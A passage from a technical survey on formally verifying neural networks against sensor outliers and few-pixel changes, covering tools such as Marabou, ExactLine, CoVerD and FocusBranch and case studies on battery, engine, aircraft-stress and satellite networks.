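Input splitting suits a query about one outlier feature, even if the network has hundreds of features, because only one range is wide. The solver can leave the narrow noise ranges whole and split any neurons that remain unstable within a piece of the wide range.

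Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, combine both kinds of split in Marabou. The solver first gets five seconds to check the full range. If it times out, the procedure halves the widest range and tries each half with a time limit 1.5 times as long, repeating this after each timeout. Each half inherits the conflict clauses from earlier attempts, which record the on-off combinations that the solver has already ruled out. This is sound because a combination that allows no violation anywhere in a range allows none in part of it. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, inheriting the clauses cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

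φ₇ has since become part of a standard test. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) includes it in the ACAS Xu benchmark with a limit of 116 seconds, about an eightieth of the time ReluVal needed. A year later, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* lists many queries from this benchmark that several tools answered in under ten seconds.

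### The last straight piece

Faster solvers do not change how a ReLU network behaves far from its training data. The inputs that share one on-off combination form a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. As t grows, the input moves along a straight line and can never return to a region it has left. The number of regions is finite, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the output is

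f(t) = a + bt

for some constants a and b.

The slope b is the network's output when all biases are 0, the free feature is 1 and the other features are 0. This is because max(0, z/t) equals max(0, z)/t for positive t, so dividing all the inputs and biases by t also divides the output by t. As t grows, this division shrinks the biases and the other features towards 0, while the free feature becomes 1. Setting the free feature to −1 instead gives the change in output per unit of downward movement.

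In the running example, the first run gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the second, in which both neurons are off, gives 0. The recorded values of the other features affect only the constant a and the position of the last bend, so the slope is the same for every record.

A regression output can stay within a fixed tolerance for all t only if b is 0. If b is positive and the output is still within tolerance at the last bend, it leaves the tolerance at

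t = (f(x*) + c − a)/b.

The running example has f(x*) = 1, c = 1.4, a = 1.8 and b = 0.1, so its output is too high for every x₁ above 6. In the negative direction the output stays at 0, and no negative reading takes it outside the tolerance.

Changing the output weight from −0.9 to −1 makes the upward slope 0. The output then rises to 2 at x₁ = 2 and stays there, so it is stable for every x₁. A slope of 0 does not guarantee stability, because the output can exceed the tolerance before the last bend.

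Training rarely produces weights that cancel exactly. With an output weight of −0.999, the slope is 0.001 and the network stays within the tolerance until x₁ = 402. With −0.95, it stays within the tolerance until x₁ = 10. Both networks would be acceptable for a sensor that cannot report more than 10, but they would fail a query without an upper limit. A SAT answer to an unlimited query is therefore weak evidence that a real sensor could cause a failure.

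In a classifier, each class k has its own score a_k + b_k t on the last piece. If the classifier picks the class with the highest score, it eventually picks the one with the largest slope b_k. For example, a class with the score 1 + 0.3t overtakes one with 5 + 0.1t at t = 20. The label can stay the same for every value of t only if no other class has a larger slope. If two classes have equal slopes, the one with the larger constant a_k scores higher.

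The slopes are the same for every record, so if one class has a larger slope than all the others, a sufficiently extreme value of a single feature gives every record that class's label, whatever its other features are. Any record that starts with a different label must change label at some finite value of t. ACAS Xu chooses the class with the lowest score, so it eventually chooses the one with the smallest slope.

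### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost every input, multiplying the whole input by a growing factor α makes the network's softmax confidence in one of the classes approach 100 percent. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights on all the features in any linear region, a condition that they consider very weak. Users therefore can't rely on low confidence to identify and reject predictions on such extreme inputs.

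Confidence rises because the gap between the scores grows. For the two scores above, the gap at t = 45 is 5, which gives a confidence of 99.3 percent. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence predictions will not catch these inputs, and neither will temperature rescaling, which divides all the scores by a constant.

Their theorem covers scaling all features together, but an outlier may affect only one. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a version for a single scaled feature. Their result depends on the table of slopes in the last region, which has one row per class and one column per feature. If the table contains no zeros, the predicted probabilities level off. If the slopes for the scaled feature also differ from class to class, the confidence in one class approaches 100 percent.

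Multiplying a recorded value of 0 leaves it at 0, so the argument doesn't directly cover a drug dose of 0 mistyped as 500. Adding to the feature instead of multiplying it gives the same straight last piece and the same conclusion.

Ulmer and Cinà also considered ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. If every network in the ensemble meets the no-zeros condition, four common measures of uncertainty settle at fixed values as the feature grows, so they stop distinguishing a strange input from a stranger one. The condition can fail where the boundary between two classes runs parallel to the scaled feature. In one of their plots of synthetic data, about 6.3 percent of the points had a zero in the table. An ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members did not show the same large areas of constant uncertainty.

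Both theorems require inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Neither theorem directly applies to a sensor with a finite range, either. A network may still be overconfident at the sensor's maximum, but finding out requires checking that particular network.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, propose adding an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. Its score is

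w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + w_d g_d² + constant,

where g₁ to g_d are the values of the last hidden layer and all the weights are positive. Far from the data, the ordinary scores grow at most in proportion to t, while this one can grow with t². Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can approach 100 percent confidence in a network with this addition. For ReLU networks, under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues, the extra class wins for almost every input if the scaling factor is large enough.

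Verification is still needed with the extra class, because that class may have the highest score only at values beyond the sensor's range. A query can permit the full range of the faulty feature and search for an input that receives any label other than the original one or the extra class. UNSAT then means that the network either keeps its answer or flags the input. The squares complicate verification because a solver for piecewise linear networks has to approximate them. In a ReLU network, a sufficiently large multiple of g₁ + … + g_d would also outgrow the ordinary scores while keeping the network piecewise linear.

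Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on an additional set of unusual inputs, so its behaviour at moderate distances depends on that set. They also note that layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer for each input, keeps the scores bounded. Batch normalisation does not keep them bounded, because it uses fixed scales from the training data. The extra class does not help with regression, where clipping the input to a finite interval is a simpler way to stop the drift.

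### Finding the breaking value

Instead of asking whether one particular range is safe, an engineer can look for the smallest error that breaks the tolerance. If the other features keep their recorded values, this doesn't require a search. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe an exact method called ExactLine, which follows a straight line of inputs through the network one layer at a time. If a neuron's weighted sum changes linearly from q at one end of a piece to r at the other, it crosses zero at the fraction

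−q/(r − q)

of the way along, provided that this fraction is between 0 and 1. ExactLine cuts the piece at every such crossing and passes the resulting pieces to the next layer.

In the running example, suppose x₁ goes from −1 to 10. The first weighted sum also goes from −1 to 10 and crosses zero 1/11 of the way along, at x₁ = 0. The second goes from −3 to 8 and crosses zero 3/11 of the way along, at x₁ = 2. Running the network at −1, 0, 2 and 10 gives outputs of 0, 0, 2 and 2.8. The limit of 2.4 is halfway between the last two outputs, so the output reaches it halfway between 2 and 10, at x₁ = 6.

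For l layers of d neurons each, the number of pieces along the line grows at most in proportion to dˡ. This is polynomial in d for a fixed number of layers, while the number of on-off combinations over the whole input space can be exponential. In practice, most neurons never switch along the line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

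ExactLine found a short stretch of "strong left" advice in an ACAS Xu network that sampling had missed, inside a long stretch of "weak left". The test varied only the distance to the other aircraft in a head-on encounter. Combining many lines also revealed a region behind the aircraft where the network may advise turning towards an intruder on the left.

ExactLine covers only the points on a line, so it cannot prove stability when the other features contain noise. It can still find a counterexample before the slower search begins, as Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest. For an outlier query, the natural line varies the free feature and holds the others at their recorded values.

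Input splitting can also locate the input value beyond which a network starts to violate a property. In one test from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, an ACAS Xu network was supposed to advise a strong right turn at every distance from 400 to 10,000 feet, with the other four features fixed. ReluVal divided the range into 262,144 pieces and found no violations up to 6,402.36 feet, but many beyond that.

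A binary search on the upper limit would reach the same resolution with 18 queries, since 2¹⁸ is 262,144, but it would find only the first violation. In a second test, ReluVal found unsafe values between −0.2 and −0.186 and again between −0.103 and 0, with a safe gap between them. An engineer who wants to reject bad readings at run time needs to know both unsafe ranges.

Marabou can find the smallest breaking value more directly if developers extend it to perform optimisation. The solver then minimises the free feature over all inputs that violate the tolerance. It keeps the best counterexample found so far and continues searching, discarding any subproblem whose relaxation rules out a better one.

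In the running example with x₁ up to 10 and y ≥ 2.4, the relaxation alone shows that no violation can occur below x₁ = 1.64. The solver then splits on the first neuron. If the neuron is off, the output cannot reach 2.4. If it is on, the relaxation gives a minimum x₁ of 6. Running the network at x₁ = 6 produces 2.4, so 6 is the exact breaking value. The solver needed only one split, whereas a binary search would have needed a series of overlapping queries to narrow an interval around 6.

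Binary search takes less computation if later queries can reuse conflict clauses from earlier ones. Elsaleh and colleagues let each query reuse the clauses from all earlier queries with larger ranges. The binary search in the previous section tried upper limits of 10, 7.5, 6.25, 5.625 and 5.9375. The last query could reuse clauses from the first three, but not from 5.625, because a combination that is safe up to 5.625 might contain a violation just above it.

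Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on local robustness, searching for the largest safe radius, to within 0.001, around each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Inheriting clauses reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185. More than 800 searches still timed out, although the network had only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The saving might differ for a single wide feature, which they did not test in this experiment.

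The third experiment used very wide ranges. The goal was to find, in pictures of traffic signs, a small set of pixels that guarantees the classification while all the other pixels vary over their full range. Only 70 of 1,000 pictures produced any reusable clauses. For those 70, reusing the clauses reduced the average set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

Another way to speed up the search is to make each query faster. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BMiner, a tool designed to do this. A "verdict boundary" here is the number of neuron splits after which the bounds are tight enough to prove a subproblem safe, not a breaking value of the input. A standard solver recalculates the bounds after every split. BMiner estimates from the bounds so far how many splits it will need, makes them all at once, and adjusts if the estimate was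 too high or too low.

This works because additional splits usually tighten the bounds. On four of the five networks that Ren and colleagues tested, the bounds never loosened along at least 97 percent of the search paths, and on the fifth the figure was 72 percent. Over 500 image queries, BMiner's average time was 17 to 29 percent lower than α,β-CROWN's, depending on the network. In the worst case, BMiner was 16.7 percent slower because it jumped too far ahead and had to backtrack.

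## Outliers whose position is unknown

Each query so far specifies its free feature in advance. This works when an engineer suspects a particular sensor, but a record of 400 sensor values may contain a fault anywhere, and perhaps two or three at once. The verifier must then prove that the output stays stable when any set of up to k features takes any permitted values. The methods for this come from image classification, where researchers study attackers who change a few pixels drastically and leave the rest unchanged.

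### The ℓ0 ball

For a recorded input x* and a number k, the ℓ0 ball is the set of all inputs in the domain that differ from x* in at most k features:

x_i ≠ x*_i for at most k features i.

The ℓ0 "norm" counts how many features have changed, regardless of how much, so a change from 6.8 to 6.9 counts the same as a change from 6.8 to 68. Local robustness instead limits the size of each change but not the number of features that change.

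The network from the earlier examples has two features and the output y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.9 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). The reference input (1, 0) gives y = 1, so a tolerance of 1.4 allows outputs from −0.4 to 2.4. Suppose each feature can range from −1 to 4 and k = 1. The ℓ0 ball then consists of a horizontal and a vertical line segment through (1, 0). On the horizontal segment, x₁ + x₂ is at most 4 and y is at most 2.2. On the vertical segment, the sum is at most 5 and y is at most 2.3. The output is never negative, so the network is stable whichever feature is wrong.

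Checking every set of k features in this way becomes impractical as k grows. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, 80,007,984 triples, 15.6 billion sets of four and about 320 trillion sets of six. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, measured about 16 milliseconds per check for a fast GPU-based verifier on a small network. At that speed, one GPU would need about eight years to check every set of four.

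Freeing every feature at once takes a single query. It is sound because the resulting box contains the whole ℓ0 ball, so an UNSAT answer rules out a violation for every choice of k features. But the box also contains inputs in which every feature has changed. In the example it includes (4, 4), where y is 2.6, so the query returns SAT even though no single faulty feature can cause a violation. For an image classifier, the box is the set of all possible images, and UNSAT would mean that the network gives every image the same label.

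It is also possible to describe the ℓ0 ball exactly. Each feature, with limits a_i and b_i, gets a switch s_i that is either 0 or 1:

x*_i − s_i(x*_i − a_i) ≤ x_i ≤ x*_i + s_i(b_i − x*_i)

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n ≤ k.

A switch at 0 holds the feature at its recorded value, and a switch at 1 frees it. Optimisers for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear constraints with whole-number variables, accept these switches directly. In Marabou, a user could force each switch to 0 or 1 by requiring s − max(0, 2s − 1) = 0, which adds one ReLU per feature. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) gave a commercial optimiser the whole problem for k from 3 to 6. It proved 1,245 cases on fully connected networks but none on convolutional networks, the usual type for images, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch.

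### Covering designs

If a network is stable when ten particular features are free, it is also stable when any two of those ten are free. One query on a larger set can therefore replace many queries on smaller sets, as long as every set of k features lies inside at least one of the larger sets. A collection of larger sets, or blocks, that meets this condition is called a covering design.

For seven features and k = 2 there are 21 pairs. The following seven blocks contain all of them:

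{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

For instance, the fourth block contains the pair 4 and 7. Each block contains three of the 21 pairs, so covering them all takes at least seven blocks of three. The user runs one query per block, leaving its three features free and fixing the other four. If all seven queries return UNSAT, the network is stable under any two outliers.

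Suppose instead that the query for {3,4,6} fails. This doesn't prove that two outliers can break the network, because the counterexample may change all three features. The user checks the pairs {3,4}, {3,6} and {4,6} separately. If all three pass, the user has needed ten queries instead of 21. If one of them returns SAT, its counterexample changes at most two features and is a real violation.

Calzone, a verifier published in 2023 by researchers at the Technion in Israel, automates this procedure. It passes each block to GPUPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation on a GPU. When GPUPoly cannot prove a block, Calzone replaces it with a covering of smaller blocks, and it sends blocks of exactly k pixels to an exact solver. This makes the method sound and, given enough time, complete. Smaller blocks usually pass where large ones often fail, but covering the same cases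 takes many more of them. To choose the sizes, Calzone tries 400 random blocks of each size to estimate how often they pass and how long they take, then calculates which sequence of sizes should be fastest.

### CoVerD

At k = 5, Calzone often failed to finish within five hours. One reason is that its coverings were much larger than necessary. Shapira and colleagues found that their size was on average 4 times the best general lower bound for k = 4 and 8.4 times the bound for k = 5.

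Much smaller coverings exist in finite geometry, a branch of mathematics in which "lines" and "planes" contain a finite number of points. The seven blocks above are an example. These constructions exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 is not one of them. Even when the number fits, the blocks may be too large to use. For 364 pixels and k = 5, the only such covering has blocks of 121 pixels, and a network is unlikely to be stable when a third of the pixels can take any value.

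CoVerD, the tool that Shapira and colleagues built, starts from a covering with too many points and deletes the surplus. If only features 1 to 4 exist, deleting 5, 6 and 7 from the seven blocks leaves

{1,2,4}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4}, {1}, {2}, {1,3}.

The blocks with a single feature contain no pair, so the tool can skip them. The other four together contain all six pairs. Because the blocks now differ in size, these coverings can have fewer blocks than the lower bound for blocks of equal size. They fall below it by 8 percent on average for k = 4 and 15 percent for k = 5.

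Shapira and colleagues also proved that the average block size and the variance don't depend on which points remain. CoVerD can therefore estimate the running time of each candidate covering without constructing it. In one run, for a handwritten digit with k = 4, one candidate came from a geometry with 292,561 points and blocks of 12,720. Keeping 784 random points leaves an average of 784 · 12,720/292,561, or about 34, in each of 292,561 blocks. Another candidate had fewer than half as many blocks, with an average size of 41. GPUPoly verified 94 percent of the sampled sets of 34 pixels but only 66 percent of those of 41, so CoVerD chose the smaller blocks. The proof covered all 15.6 billion sets of four pixels and took 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs, with 659,326 calls to GPUPoly and none to the exact solver.

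The experiments used standard collections of images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). On images found to be robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for k = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for k = 5. Shapira and colleagues then tried harder cases, with k = 5 or 6 on three networks and a limit of five hours per image. CoVerD reached an answer in 73 percent of these cases, and some of its proofs for six pixels took at most 42 minutes.

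### The convex hull of the ℓ0 ball

CoVerD still checks more than necessary. When it lets a block of 34 pixels vary, GPUPoly has to account for all 34 changing at once, although at most four will.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, removed this excess. Bound propagation repeatedly needs the largest and smallest values of a linear function w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n over the permitted inputs. Changing feature i alone can raise this function by at most

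d_i = max(w_i(b_i − x*_i), w_i(a_i − x*_i)).

For a box, the upper bound is the function's value at x* plus all the d_i. For the ℓ0 ball, it is the value at x* plus only the k largest d_i. The lower bound works the same way, with the k largest decreases.

In the two-feature example, the first weighted sum is z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which equals 1 at the reference input. Feature 1 can raise it by 3 or lower it by 2, and feature 2 can raise it by 4 or lower it by 1. The box upper bound is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. For k = 1, the upper bound is 1 + 4 = 5 and the lower bound is 1 − 2 = −1. This range is the same as in the earlier query with x₁ as the only free feature, so the rest of the proof is the same too.

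This bound is as tight as a linear bound can be. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and a linear function has the same maximum over both. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen showed exactly what the hull of an ℓ0 ball looks like. For each feature, let δ_i be the distance it has moved from its recorded value, as a fraction of the distance to the limit on that side. The hull consists of all inputs in the box with

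δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_n ≤ k.

Allowing the switches s_i to take fractional values gives the same hull, so a user can describe it to any linear solver. UNSAT over the hull proves stability over the ℓ0 ball. A SAT answer may be a false alarm, because the hull also contains points outside the ball. For example, the hull of the cross contains (2.5, 2), where both features have moved halfway to their limits.

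Dropping the box limits and keeping only the sum condition adds almost no volume for many features. However, the upper bound then adds k times the largest d_i, because one feature can use the whole allowance and move far beyond its limit. In tests with k above 4, this was worse than the plain box.

The tighter bound cannot replace coverings when any pixel in the image may change. With k = 1, it proved robustness for 94 of the 97 robust digit images on a fully connected network, but for none of the 94 on the largest convolutional network. It also proved none of the 219 robust cases with clothing images or colour photographs. For a single outlier in an unknown position, 784 separate queries are more reliable.

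The bound works well inside CoVerD because it lets larger blocks pass. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, which covered the same three image collections and values of k up to 6, the bound made the tool 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. For one digit with k = 4, the time fell from about four hours to 74 minutes. The combined tool settled all 47 digit cases within five hours, proving 39 robust and finding counterexamples for eight, while CoVerD alone ran out of time on six of the 47 in every run.

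### FocusBranch

Both versions of CoVerD require each set of k pixels to lie inside a single block. FocusBranch, published in November 2026, can instead fix the positions of the altered pixels one at a time.

Suppose that k = 2 and the correct class leads by 10 points. The relaxation shows that altering each of the five pixels could reduce this lead by at most 7, 5, 2, 1 and 1 points respectively. The two largest reductions add up to 12, so the bound over the whole ℓ0 ball can't prove robustness. FocusBranch then fixes one pixel as altered and lets the other be anywhere. If the fixed pixel is the third, the worst reduction is 2 + 7 = 9, so every pair containing it is safe. For the fourth and fifth pixels, the worst reduction is 8, so their pairs are safe too. Only the pair of the first two pixels remains, and FocusBranch passes it to an exact solver. This takes seven checks instead of ten: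 one for the whole ball, five for single pixels and one for the remaining pair. With 784 pixels and again only one remaining pair, it would take 786 checks instead of 306,936.

In practice, the tool recalculates the relaxation for each case, which usually tightens the bounds further. It can also combine positions with coverings. Each subproblem consists of a set S of pixels and a number l, and allows at most k − l altered pixels outside S. The subproblem is the whole ℓ0 ball when l = 0, and a block of the kind CoVerD uses when l = k. FocusBranch samples subproblems at each level and starts at the level that should take the least time.

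Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks for the same three image collections, with four GPUs and a limit of 30 minutes per image (an hour for the largest network). They first removed images for which they had found a counterexample, mostly with σ-zero, a gradient-based attack by Cinà, Villani and colleagues. The table shows how many of the remaining cases each tool proved. The times are averages over the cases that FocusBranch proved.

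| k | Cases | FocusBranch | Average time | CoVerD with the hull bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) | 13 s | 950 (99.6%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 32 s | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 108 s | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 222 s | 131 (20.3%) |

Plain CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 cases at k = 5. The percentages make the networks look more robust than they are because they exclude images with known counterexamples. The eleven networks tested at every k correctly classified 1,058 images in total. Altering six or fewer pixels was already known to change the label for 412 of these. FocusBranch's 367 proofs at k = 6 therefore cover about a third of the correctly classified images.

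Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from processing many subproblems in one batch, which makes better use of the hardware. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on one GPU without parallel processing, mostly at k = 5 and 6. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch proved 292 cases and CoVerD with the hull bound proved 197. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch proved 140 and CoVerD proved 155. A neuron in a convolutional network depends on few pixels, so a few altered pixels can include most of the ones that affect it, and the bounds are loose until all k positions are restricted. On these networks, FocusBranch therefore nearly always starts with blocks, as CoVerD does.

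### A range error in auto_LiRPA

Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for bound propagation, out of their comparison because it reported some images as verified even though other tools had found counterexamples with no more than k altered pixels. Its method is sound, and with its default relaxation it should give the same bound as FocusBranch at l = 0. Deng and colleagues traced the problem to the code for ℓ0 balls, which assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, whatever limits the user supplies. The networks in the comparison can take standardised inputs, which go outside that range.

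For sensor data, such an error could exclude the values the query is about. For the ten readings used earlier to compare outlier rules, the standardised range from 0 to 1 corresponds to readings from 20.2 to 48.3. The faulty reading of 100 lies outside this range, so a "verified" result that relied on the range would not cover it.

Users can protect themselves by rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 between its own limits:

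u_i = (x_i − a_i)/(b_i − a_i).

To keep the network's output the same, they multiply the first-layer weights of feature i by b_i − a_i and add w_i a_i to each neuron's bias, where w_i is the original weight. Running a verifier on a few inputs with known counterexamples is also worthwhile, since Deng and colleagues discovered the error this way. Rounding and other sources of wrong answers need separate checks.

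### From pixels to sensors

The experiments with these three tools all used images, but much of the mathematics applies to any bounded features. A covering depends only on k and the number of features. The hull theorem of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen allows different limits for each feature, whereas earlier versions of the bound assumed a range of 0 to 1.

Many networks for sensor or tabular data have so few features that they don't need coverings. ACAS Xu has five, which gives ten pairs. With 400 sensor values, there are 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million triples. At 16 milliseconds per check, the pairs would take 21 minutes and the triples about two days if every set passes on the first attempt.

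Wide ranges are a bigger obstacle. All pixels share the same brightness scale, but a sensor may be able to report values dozens of standard deviations from its mean. Since d_i is proportional to the distance to the limit, one such feature can dominate every bound it appears in. In a covering of 30 features with blocks of ten, it would appear in about a third of the blocks, and all of these might fail. CoVerD's planning would also become less reliable, because it predicts success from a block's size and not from the features in it. Branching over positions seems better suited to unequal ranges, since it can rule out the harmless features early and then branch only on the few that remain. It would lose that advantage if most features had wide ranges.

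The ℓ0 ball also fixes all the other features at their recorded values, which is reasonable for pixels but not for noisy sensors. A covering can handle noise if each query lets the features outside the block vary by their measurement error ε_i. If each feature's full range includes its noise range, the upper hull bound becomes the value at x*, plus the sum of |w_i|ε_i over all features, plus the sum of the k largest values of d_i − |w_i|ε_i.

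Counting features can also be misleading, because one faulty sensor may affect several of them. A network might receive the latest temperature, its hourly average and its maximum, all from the same thermometer. Each pixel in a colour image similarly has three brightness values. Deng and colleagues count a pixel as one position and let all three change, so k = 3 frees nine inputs. For sensors, k should likewise count the devices that can fail, and each device should free all the features that depend on it.

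## Results on sensor, aircraft and medical networks

Researchers have applied verifiers to networks that monitor batteries, engines, aircraft structures and satellites, and to one that chooses drug doses. Most of these studies allow inputs to differ from the recorded values by a few percent, so their proofs cover outliers caused by real faults only if those faults stay within that range.

### How large sensor faults get

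*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents SensorFault-Bench, a set of eight simulated faults for testing models that forecast from sensor data. The faults are based on earlier research. Two of them distort the timing of the readings. The table shows the other six, with standard deviations (SD) taken from the training data.

| Fault | What earlier research documents | Strongest setting in the benchmark |
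|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 1.2 to 60% of the nominal value in aerospace | 0.75 SD |
| Gain error | readings multiplied by 0.3 to 0.7 in aerospace | multiplied by 0.25 |
| Noise | experiments with 0.5 to 3 times the local SD | 1 SD |
| Spike | isolated outliers lasting one time step | 7.5 SD |
| Stuck sensor | constant readings | the whole input window |
| Missing data | gaps from transmission delays | about half the window |

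Windmann and colleagues chose the strongest settings as stress tests, not as estimates of what is common in practice. Larger errors do occur. The infusion-pump error was a change of 900 percent, and the missing-data code −999 was 36 standard deviations below the mean of the ten readings used earlier. One cause can also affect many features. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery disturbed every temperature channel.

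### Battery charge and engine life

Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, checked two convolutional networks that read 30 time steps of sensor data. One estimates the charge of a battery from five features, so it receives 150 numbers. The other estimates the remaining life of a jet engine from 17 features, or 510 numbers. The study distinguishes four kinds of noise:

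- one feature at one time step, as in a brief spike
- one feature at every time step, as with a failing sensor
- all features at one time step, as in a transmission glitch
- all features at every time step

The verifier represents the permitted inputs as a star set, which consists of all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Cα ≤ d.

Here c is the recorded input, each v_i is a direction in which the input can change, and the linear constraints Cα ≤ d limit the coefficients α. One direction is enough to represent noise on a single reading.

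In the two-feature network from the earlier sections, if x₁ ranges from −1 to 5 and x₂ = 0, the input set is the star (2, 0) + α(3, 0), with α between −1 and 1. The first layer's weights and biases then give z₁ = 2 + 3α and z₂ = 3α. Because both sums depend on the same α, the star preserves the relationship between them, which plain intervals do not.

An exact analysis splits the star in two at an unstable ReLU, which for the first neuron happens at α = −2/3. Pal and colleagues used the approximate version, which keeps a single star and adds a coefficient bounded by a relaxation of the ReLU. This version is faster and still sound, but incomplete.

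For the battery, the estimated charge had to stay within 5 percent of the true charge. Pal and colleagues tested 100 consecutive inputs with noise of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percent of a feature's mean. With noise on one randomly chosen feature, they proved all 100 inputs stable at every noise level. Each proof took about 0.7 seconds when only the last of the 30 readings was noisy and 21 seconds when all 30 were. They didn't report results for the other four features.

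With noise on all five features, every proof succeeded at a noise level of 1 percent and none did at 2.5 percent. On average, 74 percent of the computed output range lay within the tolerance at 2.5 percent noise, and 36 percent did at 5 percent. This share roughly halved as the noise doubled, which suggests that the width of the output range grows in proportion to the noise. If so, the range becomes wider than the tolerance at about 1.8 percent noise.

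The engine network did much worse. Its estimate had to stay within 10 cycles of the true remaining life, and only 13 of 100 inputs passed with noise on one reading. The main cause was the network's inaccuracy, not the noise. The average overlap between the computed output range and the tolerance was also 13 percent, so for the other 87 inputs the range lay entirely outside the tolerance. The range always includes the output for the noise-free input, so the network was already wrong by more than 10 cycles on those inputs without noise. Comparing the output with the network's own noise-free prediction would have shown the effect of noise separately from the network's existing error.

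As noise on all 30 readings of one engine feature increased, the number of passes fell from 13 to 8. The study's text gives noise levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent of the mean, but its results table lists 1, 2.5 and 5 percent. Pal and colleagues left out noise on all 17 features at every time step because the computation was too slow. *NNV3* (2026) extends their software, NNV, to new kinds of networks, and Ladner and colleagues list NNV in fifth place in the 2026 competition.

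These changes are all smaller than a serious outlier. A 10 percent error is within the documented range for constant offsets, but a 60 percent error is six times as large. Percentages of the mean are also a poor measure for some features. A current that alternates between charging and discharging can have a mean near zero, so even a change of 10 percent of the mean would be tiny.

### Stress in aircraft parts

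Airbus has developed networks that predict the stress in aircraft parts from the loads on the aircraft, replacing simulations that are too slow for routine use. Accurate predictions would allow maintenance to be based on each aircraft's flight history instead of a worst case for the whole fleet. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested prototypes with 216 inputs, two layers of 165 ReLUs and 81 outputs.

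All 216 inputs could change at once, each by up to 5 percent of its own value. The tolerance was 1 for predicted stresses between −10 and 10, and 5 percent of the prediction outside that range. It therefore dropped from 1 to about 0.5 just beyond either threshold and returned to 1 only when the prediction reached 20 or −20. Most violations involved predictions above 10 or below −10.

Airbus had previously checked stability by running the network on random inputs near each test record. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced this with three steps. They first use a gradient-based attack to look for a violation in any of the 81 outputs. If they find none, they try to prove stability using bound propagation with CROWN. They then run an exact solver for mixed-integer linear programs on the records that are still undecided. The table shows the results for 1,000 records and two versions of the network,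 one trained for 2 passes through the data and the other for 500.

| Training passes | Violations found by attack | Proved by bounds | Proved by exact solver | Time, all three steps | Time, exact solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 442 | 554 | 4 | 16.6 s | 267 s |
| 500 | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

The exact solver found no violation that the attack had missed, so testing alone would have identified every unstable record. However, only the proofs could show that the search was complete. Longer training made the proofs harder without making the network more stable. In the network trained for 500 passes, the last 23 records took 307 of the 320 seconds.

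A 5 percent error is near the lower end of the documented offsets. Because the limit is a percentage of the recorded value, the query excludes a sensor that drops to zero, a change of 100 percent, and an input recorded as zero can't change at all. Widening the range for all 216 inputs would help little because about 44 percent of the records already fail at 5 percent. A query that lets one load vary over its full range could still succeed, and the same three steps would apply, but Ducoffe and colleagues don't report such a test.

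### Anomalies in satellite reaction wheels

A satellite turns by changing the speed of a spinning disc called a reaction wheel. Researchers at Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology built a system that detects early signs of wheel failure, and they describe its verification in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*. The system includes two neural networks, each with a single hidden layer of ten ReLUs. Each network classifies one type of anomaly as absent or as having one of three levels of urgency.

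A program converts the sensor readings into the networks' input, a histogram of estimated changes in wheel friction over time. The researchers knew of no tool that could analyse this program formally, so they estimated its possible outputs by sampling. They made ten disturbed copies of each recorded series, ran the program on every copy and noted the lowest and highest value in each histogram bin. These values were the bounds of the box that Marabou searched.

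Using 100 copies instead of ten widened the box by only about 2 percent, but an unsampled disturbance might still produce a histogram outside it. An UNSAT answer proves that the network is stable within the box, but not that the whole system is stable under the original disturbance.

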